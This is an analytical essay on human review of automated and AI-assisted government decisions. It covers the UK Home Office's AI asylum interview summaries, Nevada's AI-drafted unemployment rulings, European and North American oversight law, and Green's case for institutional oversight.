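The case for automating approvals depends on wrongful approvals doing limited harm. That is often true of tourist visas, but not of gun licenses. If wrongly licensing someone does $1 million of harm on average, it is worth spending $20 to have an official check an application whenever the chance of wrongly approving it is more than 1 in 50,000. No model for gun licensing is likely to be that accurate, so an official should check every application.

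In some fields it isn't clear which decision is favorable, because leniency toward one person can put another at risk. Allegheny County's low-risk default spares parents an investigation, which is good for most of them but possibly terrible for a child whose danger isn't in the records. Releasing a defendant or closing a domestic violence case raises the same problem. An agency in these fields can't protect everyone by letting software make only the lenient decisions.

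A wrongful approval of benefits may hurt the family that received it, because they may have to repay money they have already spent. An agency that approves claims automatically should therefore write off overpayments that its software caused, unless the claimant misled the agency.

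## AI summaries and drafts in asylum and benefits casework

Canada's visa model approves the eligibility of routine applicants, and officers read the other files. Some agencies now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help read case files. In Britain a model summarizes interviews with people seeking asylum, and in Nevada one drafts rulings on unemployment benefits. An official makes the decision in both places, so these tools are decision support.

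AI summaries and drafts change the official's task more than a risk score does. An official who doubts a score can compare it with the facts of the case. A summary contains only the facts the model selected, so an official who relies on it can reason carefully and still get the case wrong.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

A summary can omit something important, distort what someone said, or invent something nobody said. Suppose an asylum seeker named Samira says early in her interview that a militia in her home town threatened to kill her because she refused to pay them. She moved to the capital, 300 miles away, and stayed with a cousin for four months before leaving the country. Forty questions later, the interviewer asks what the cousin does for a living. Samira says he runs a phone shop, and adds that he told her to leave because two men from the militia had come in and asked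 for her by name.

The model's summary reads: "The applicant refused to pay a local militia, which threatened to kill her. She moved to the capital and lived with a cousin for four months before leaving the country."

All of this is true. But Britain can refuse asylum to someone who could reasonably live safely elsewhere in their own country, and according to this summary, Samira had already done so. The visit to the shop is the best evidence that she wasn't safe there.

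If the summary said she "feared the militia might look for her in the capital", that would be a distortion, because she said they had already come. If it said she had reported the threats to the police, that would be an invention, because she never mentioned the police. An official can catch both errors by checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript. That check won't reveal the omission, because every sentence in the summary matches the transcript. To find it, the official has to read the whole transcript or remember the interview.

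### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, tested two AI tools between May and December 2024. One summarizes interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other is a chat-style search tool that finds and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who had each tool with officials who didn't.

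| | Interview summaries | Country-policy search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who wanted to keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, so reviews took about 72 minutes without summaries and about 49 with them. Staff reported their own times, and the department chose offices because they were available, not because they were typical. The survey about the summaries received only 26 responses, so the 23 percent of users who were not fully confident in them, a figure critics often cite, were six people.

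Technical specialists read every summary before a decision maker could use it, and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested summaries that had passed this check, and the 23 minutes does not include the time the specialists spent on it.

The department also measured the quality of decisions, which many trials of such tools don't do. Reviewers checked a sample from each group using Calibre, the department's usual quality system, and found a similar share satisfactory in both. They linked none of the faults to the summaries. The evaluation concludes that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but the pilot was too small to establish that. Even if the reviewers had checked every logged case, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points either way, so a tool that spoiled one decision in 20 could easily have gone unnoticed.

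Calibre scores are also a rough measure. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) reports that the borders inspectorate found 54 percent of one year's decisions satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62 percent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

### Live use since 2025

The Home Office had given the search tool to all asylum decision makers by July 2025. The summarizer went live on April 27, 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Norris 2026, *Asylum*).

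Specialists no longer read every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 between April and July, about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of the 203 summaries, 22 percent failed an initial assessment. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and 30 failed. How the two stages relate is unclear. If the second was a recheck of doubtful summaries from the first, 15 percent of the 203 failed in the end. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, though the specialists may have applied a different standard.

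*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the marking form, which the department released under freedom of information law. Specialists score each summary for relevance, which covers omissions, but a poor relevance score can't make a summary fail. Samira's summary could therefore pass, and the 22 percent may exclude omissions, the errors decision makers are least likely to notice.

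If 15 percent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, staff received about 10,500 bad ones. Illingworth reports that the inbox for reporting errors received seven messages in four months. Staff may have spotted many more errors and worked around them, so the department can't use the inbox to estimate how often the tool goes wrong.

Staff opinion is mixed. In the inspectorate's mid-2025 survey, before the summarizer's general release, 52 percent of those who gave a view agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15 percent disagreed. Forty percent agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 28 percent disagreed. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. If the department withdrew its own tools, as campaigners want, some staff might use these instead.

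Open Rights Group doubts that the tools have sped up casework. By its analysis, the department made 42 percent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. These figures show no sign of a large time saving, but they don't establish that summaries slow people down, because output also depends on staffing and on how many claims are waiting. The backlog had shrunk, and decision makers were leaving at an annual rate of 42 percent in the year to May 2025.

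### Does anyone still read the transcript?

The department's main defense is that its tools don't decide claims. Norris told Parliament that decision makers must read all the evidence, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In the pilot, no one interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision.

A human reader can also miss one answer in a 50-page transcript, and Tuckett's inspectors found decisions that had assessed the relevant facts poorly. A fair test would compare how often officials overlook such a fact with and without a summary, but the pilots did not measure this.

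Many officials also have the advantage of having interviewed the claimant themselves. In the inspectorate's survey, 73 percent of decision makers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. An official who heard Samira mention the shop may remember it. Allegheny's call screeners could correct faulty scores for much the same reason.

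But the 23 minutes were saved because officials spent less time on transcripts. The summary may have reminded them of the interview, so that they read the full record faster, or they may have skipped parts of it. The pilot doesn't show which, and skipping would break the rule that officials read everything. They are under pressure to skip, since 84 percent of the decision makers surveyed said that senior managers prioritized quantity over quality.

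In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that staff have no duty to check the tools' output against the source. This is consistent with the minister's answer, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. They also object that applicants don't know the department is using AI and can't see or correct the summary. Illingworth points out that applicants are allowed to correct the interview record. The department therefore already accepts that they can find mistakes its staff miss.

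The search tool raises a similar problem. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* notes that it can produce summaries of summaries, because the country notes already condense other sources. The department requires decision makers to open the full note, which limits the risk if they comply. By August 2026 the department had stopped testing the search tool, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

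Open Rights Group also commissioned the *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process*, published in March 2026. It concludes that the department's use of the tools is probably unlawful, partly because the department did not follow the government's own guidance on AI. It also warns of a breach of data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries about themselves. A court could disagree, but applicants may now use the opinion's arguments to challenge refusals.

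The department says it completed equality assessments for both tools, but Computing reports that the department refused to give the summarizer's assessment to Foxglove, one of the groups that challenged its visa tool. In October 2026 a spokesperson said the department regularly monitored the tools and would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for information while planning its inspections for the following year.

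This evidence justifies bringing back more of the checking that the pilot relied on, although it does not show how many claims, if any, officials have decided wrongly because of a summary.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Unlike tools that only summarize a case, Nevada's also drafts a conclusion for the official. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that, under the new process, software transcribes the Zoom hearing. A Google system then compares the transcript with the law and relevant past cases and recommends a decision. According to Gizmodo, the state uses an existing model instead of training a new one. The model looks up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

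The referee checks the draft's findings and the sections of law it cites, and must sign it before it takes effect. The referee has heard the witnesses and may well notice if something is missing. But signing the draft is easier than rewriting it, much as leaving Allegheny's default in place is easier than overriding it.

The state's contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers. How demanding this is depends on how often appeals succeed. If 80 percent of appeals failed, software that rejected every one would score 80 percent. A draft can also reach the right result from the wrong facts, which could matter if the case later goes to court. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use every document, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are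 skeptical*. Christopher Sewell, who directs the agency, said it had fixed both problems.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, reports that the tool cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent and "significantly improved" consistency. It gives no figures for consistency or for how often drafts were wrong. In March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, so the 75 percent figure can't come from routine use. According to a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the tool is now in use and claimants can't opt out.

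### How much checking cancels the saving

Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic who says the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". Whether the critic is right depends on how long the work takes without the tool.

An earlier article in The Nevada Independent put the average at three hours. The agency expects reviewing a draft to take 10 to 30 minutes. Suppose the referee takes 30 minutes and has to redo one ruling in ten from scratch. Redoing those rulings adds an average of 18 minutes per appeal (a tenth of 180), so each appeal takes the referee about 48 minutes, 132 fewer than before. The referee could spend two more hours on every appeal replaying the hearing and still finish slightly sooner than before. So if the three-hour figure is right, the critic is wrong about a typical appeal. But some appeals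 take only 10 minutes by hand, and a 30-minute review makes those slower.

The Home Office has much less time to spare. Suppose decision makers check each summary before relying on it, and review the transcript in the usual way if they find a fault. With faults in 22 percent of summaries, only 78 percent save the 23 minutes:

average saving = 0.78 × 23 − checking time = 18 minutes − checking time

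A check that takes more than about 18 minutes therefore takes more time than the tool saves. That may be long enough to compare a short summary with the passages it draws on, but finding Samira's missing visit would require reading the transcript, which normally takes 72 minutes to review.

Checking a sample takes far less time. If a specialist also needs 72 minutes for a full re-read, re-reading one case in 20 adds an average of 3.6 minutes per case and leaves about 19 of the 23 minutes saved. The department could re-read almost a third of its cases, about a hundred times the share it sampled, before it used up the saving.

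These sums leave out the staff time spent correcting wrong decisions. If correcting one takes 20 hours, including the appeal, then one extra wrong decision in every 52 cases would cancel a saving of 23 minutes per case. That is an increase of about 2 percentage points, much too small for the pilot to have detected. The pilot therefore can't show whether the summaries save the asylum system time overall.

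### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Officials could find distortions and inventions quickly if each sentence of a summary linked to the passage it was based on. The summarizer's designers left these links out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some users said they saved little time because the links were missing. The search tool does give references, and users found its information and references sufficient for 82 percent of queries. But the department did not compare versions with and without links, so it hasn't shown that links help officials catch errors.

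Links would not have helped Samira, because the summary doesn't mention the shop and so would have had no link about it. Software could instead highlight the parts of a transcript that are missing from the summary, so that the official reads them with particular care. This idea also needs testing.

Officials could read the whole file before the summary, which would give them a chance to notice the visit to the shop before the summary shaped their view of the case. They would lose much of the time saved on reading, though the summary could still remind them of the details when they write the decision. Neither the Home Office nor Nevada has published a test of this approach.

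Specialists doing full re-reads have at least measured error rates, which were 9 percent in the pilot and 15 or 22 percent in live use. To find omissions, the specialist should read the transcript and list the facts that could affect the claim before opening the summary. The summary should fail if it omits any fact on that list.

The Home Office could also send applicants the summary along with the interview record. Samira would probably see at once that the summary left out the men at the shop. Translating the summary and waiting for a reply would take time, and applicants without a lawyer might not realize which omissions matter. The department has not tried this, and Open Rights Group reports that it still doesn't tell applicants when it uses the tools.

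A better trial would measure the decisions directly. The department could randomly choose which claims come with a summary, then have specialists who have read the full transcripts judge the decisions without knowing which officials had a summary. It could also remove a decisive fact from the summaries of closed cases, give those cases to officials, and count how many find the fact.

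## Rules that require human review, and control of the system as a whole

British asylum officials are supposed to read all the evidence even when they have an AI summary, and a Nevada referee must sign each AI draft before it takes effect. Each of these rules covers one program, while broader laws in Europe and North America require human review of whole classes of decisions. Those laws differ on when an agency needs a reviewer, and they offer little help in telling whether the review works.

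### Europe: when has a person really decided?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A government agency will usually depend on the last exception, so it will need a statute before it can fully automate these decisions.

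Suppose a model flags Ana, the cleaner with the late wages, and an official looks at the screen for ten seconds and refuses her claim. European regulators reject a literal reading of Article 22, which would leave her unprotected because a person made the final decision. Their 2018 guidance, which Green quotes, requires human oversight to be more than a "token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but called the details a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The judgment, CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), describes the German court's concern that if only the lender's refusal counted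 as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The same reasoning could apply to public bodies. If a tax authority scores Ana and a welfare office refuses nearly everyone with her score, the tax authority may already have made an automated decision. The ruling is harder to apply to an agency that both calculates and uses a score, because that agency can explain both steps.

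It is also hard to prove that an official draws strongly on a score, because officials may have their own reasons to favor high-scoring people, as the American admissions officers mostly seem to have had.

The EU's AI Act covers the reviewer's job in more detail. Under Article 14, companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The high-risk list includes many uses in benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. An agency that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

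These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a new law moved the date to December 2027 for the uses on that list. The European Union adopted this law in July 2026. Public bodies get even longer for systems already in use. If a city starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the model doesn't have to comply until August 2, 2030. The GDPR applies to it in the meantime.

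The AI Act also probably doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt was that kind of software, so Article 14 might not apply to a European version of it, though Article 22 of the GDPR would.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which probably describes Ana's ten-second refusal. But the Act also makes automation easier by keeping the old restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, the agency must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Ana could therefore get a proper review, but only by asking for one after the refusal.

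### Canada and the United States: more review for higher stakes

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the reviewer's role depends on how much harm a decision could do. A federal department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. Green reports that at the two highest levels, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. At the lower two, software may decide alone. The visitor visa model is at level 2, so the directive doesn't require an officer to make the final decision on an application, although in practice an officer does.

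In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memo doesn't bind states or counties, which run most of the American systems described in the earlier sections.

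### Checks an agency could run

Meaningful human review needs someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published advice on how to achieve this in September 2025. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research. An agency could check each of them in its own offices:

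| Condition | A check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has a way to intervene | Ask reviewers to override a test case in the real software | Accepting takes one click and overriding takes a form |
| The reviewer has the relevant information | Give reviewers closed cases that contain known errors | The proof of the error is in a file they can't open |
| The reviewer has real authority | Interview reviewers anonymously about their past overrides | Managers question overrides but never acceptances |
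| The reviewer intends to protect people from mistakes | Compare staff targets with the purpose of the review | Staff have a target for cases closed and none for errors caught |

Polish employment offices would have failed the check on authority. Clerks had the formal power to change a jobseeker's category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned such changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

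The EDPS cites an experiment suggesting that the condition about intentions matters. The European Commission's research center studied 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these could let biased decisions through even if they had all the time and authority they needed.

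Explanations also need testing, because they can either help or mislead reviewers. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect AI recommendations did more damage when they came with simple explanations. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, and elsewhere cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance. An agency could find out which effect it gets by showing explanations to a random half of its reviewers and counting the planted errors that each half catches.

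When an agency can't review every case, it can review a sample, but a simple random sample may miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a year and 4 percent of them concern people with a rare disability. A random sample of 500 decisions will include about 20 from this group. If the system gets 10 percent of the group's cases wrong, there is a 12 percent chance that the sample contains none of those errors. If the agency instead samples 200 cases from the group, it should find about 20 errors. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors only after they have done harm.

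A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work independently. If each catches 60 percent of errors independently of the other, together they catch 84 percent. The EDPS describes a version in which neither reviewer sees the other's decision, so the second can't just go along with the first. But if both rely on the summary that left out the men who came looking for Samira, both will probably miss that fact.

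### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight do harm even when the people who write them mean well. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight.
3. The rules therefore give a false sense of security, and agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
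4. When a system fails, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the leaders and vendors who chose it.

He based the claim about governments on 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He chose ten of the documents because they concerned controversial American risk tools, so the sample is good evidence that the approach is common, but not of how common it is.

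Green's evidence that people make poor overseers comes from experiments and practice. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green argues that "meaningful" review doesn't solve the problem. Under policies that call for such review, reviewers should generally be free to override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. But people often override good advice, explanations can make them trust bad advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

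Green illustrates the false sense of security with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

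He discusses blame through the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green adds that better reviewers would not answer every objection. If a surveillance system violates people's rights even when it works perfectly, a reviewer who corrects all its mistakes only makes the system easier to defend.

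### His alternative: justify the system first

Green proposes institutional oversight, which means control of the system as a whole. He wouldn't remove the reviewers or ban algorithms, but he would require two things before an agency can use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first have to publish a written justification showing that society shouldn't rule out this use of an algorithm entirely, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with the agency's own staff, and continued monitoring of the oversight after launch. None of the 41 policies required such a test before deployment.

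The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and has to respond to them.

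### How the argument holds up

Field evidence since 2022 supports a weaker version of Green's claim about people. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than their algorithm when they overruled it, but the Dane County judge did better than the recommendations alone, and the Colorado teams apparently did better with a score than without one. So oversight sometimes works, especially when officials know something the algorithm doesn't. But an agency can't assume its own staff will oversee an algorithm well, which is a good argument for Green's demand for evidence.

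The same results show a weakness in Green's remedy, which is to leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy by itself. A cautious county might well have rejected the Colorado tool on those grounds, yet the tool seems to have helped. An agency should therefore test whether officials do better with the algorithm, even if the algorithm would do badly alone.

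Laboratory tests also can't show whether fewer children end up in hospital when the system is used. Someone has to try it on real cases, so approval should be possible in stages, starting with a small randomized trial that ends on a fixed date unless the public body renews it.

Nobody has measured how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems, so this step of the argument is plausible but unproven. Blame does not always fall on junior staff either. Australia's royal commission traced Robodebt's failures largely to ministers and senior officials, although it took that public inquiry to establish their responsibility.

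Public approval may not protect the people a system affects, because they are often few and unpopular. A council could vote for a harsh fraud model because most voters will never claim the benefit. Approval also depends on honest information. The Robodebt proposal left out income averaging, so a public vote on it would have been no better informed than the Cabinet's decision. Someone independent needs to check the agency's justification before a vote.

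Review also takes time, and delaying a good system can cause harm. Suppose a tool will prevent 20 serious injuries a year if it works, but will cause 60 a year if it doesn't, and nobody will notice for two years. If the tool is good, a six-month review leads to 10 injuries that the tool would have prevented. If the tool is bad, a review that catches every bad tool prevents 120. On these invented figures, the review is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is bad is more than about 8 percent. If the review catches only half of bad tools, the threshold rises to about 14 percent.

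The failures in the earlier sections are not a random sample, so they can't show how often new tools are bad. A tool that can issue debts warrants a longer review than one that only moves some people up a queue.

### Institutional oversight in practice

No government discussed here has adopted Green's whole proposal, but several have tried parts of it.

Canada's impact assessments require a department to state publicly what a system does and how risky it is. But the department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire, and a lower score means fewer obligations. The public also has no vote. The visa model's expansion was announced three days after its assessment was published, which left no time for objections to change the plan.

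The Netherlands opened a national register of government algorithms in December 2022. Entries cover details such as a system's purpose, its data and the role of staff, so journalists and claimants at least know what to ask about. Agencies had no legal duty to use the register at first, so a missing entry could mean an agency had no algorithm or hadn't reported it. Entries also describe only how a system is meant to work. Amsterdam published a careful account of the human checks around Smart Check, but it learned whom the model wrongly flagged only through the pilot.

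An agency can withdraw a system without a court order, as Oregon's Department of Human Services did in 2022. Since 2018, its child-abuse hotline had used a screening tool inspired by Allegheny County's. Weeks after the Associated Press reported on possible racial bias in Allegheny's tool, the department told staff that they would stop using Oregon's at the end of June. It switched to a different screening process because it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated.

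Oregon's withdrawal of its tool doesn't prove that the tool had made disparities worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny's racial gap narrowed after the county adopted its tool, so removing a tool could widen a gap. Oregon could have learned more by keeping the tool for a random share of calls while it phased in the new process, but officials who already think a tool is unfair would find that hard to defend to families.

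### An audit of the American tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) written policy on AI requires an inventory of the agency's AI uses and independent reviews of all the high-impact ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in that inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting or too sensitive for it, so outsiders could not have examined about half of them, even in outline.

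In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on how the IRS manages the risks of AI. The auditors looked for records of data quality checks in five AI use cases and found them for only one, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said that staff had done the checks but that documenting them had not been a priority. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that in some cases the agency had not yet assessed the risks.

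Without records, nobody can repeat a test after the data change or tell how carefully a check was done. But missing records don't prove that any taxpayer got a wrong decision, and five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and gave November 2026 as the date for completing impact assessments of the high-impact systems already in use. M-25-21 had given agencies until April 2026 to document the required safeguards.

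The audit still shows what institutional oversight can do that case-by-case review can't. An employee checking one tax return would have no reason to ask whether anyone had tested the data behind the model.

### When there aren't enough reviewers

Rules that require human review depend on an agency having people to do it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts. He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

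Rojas was talking about using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for IT work, not for deciding who gets food assistance. He also wanted the agents to have minimal privileges, on networks that staff monitor continuously. That can be sensible for IT tasks that staff can easily reverse, but it would be a poor arrangement for a benefit refusal, because a family may go without food before anyone reads the report. At the same event, an adviser at the US border agency spoke in favor of keeping humans in the loop.

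But the shortage he described can also affect decisions about people. The National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, argues in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that a person must review any AI output before the IRS takes enforcement action. The IRS has lost staff quickly. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that its headcount is in line with historical levels but that the cuts drove out many experienced employees. This could weaken review even if the number of reviewers stays the same, because staff who never did the job without an algorithm may be less able to spot its errors.

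An agency can work out in advance whether it has enough reviewers. Suppose it expects to issue 60,000 refusals a year and a proper review takes 30 minutes. It needs 30,000 hours of review, or 20 full-time staff who each spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews. If cuts leave it with 10, each refusal gets 15 minutes. The agency can still say that a person reviewed every refusal, and its override rate may fall simply because reviewers lack the time to find errors.

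It could instead keep the 30 minutes and issue only as many refusals as its staff can review. With 10 reviewers, that is 30,000 a year. The other cases would have to wait or be approved, so this works best where a wrongful approval does little harm. Where both waiting and approving are dangerous, as in child protection, the agency needs more staff.
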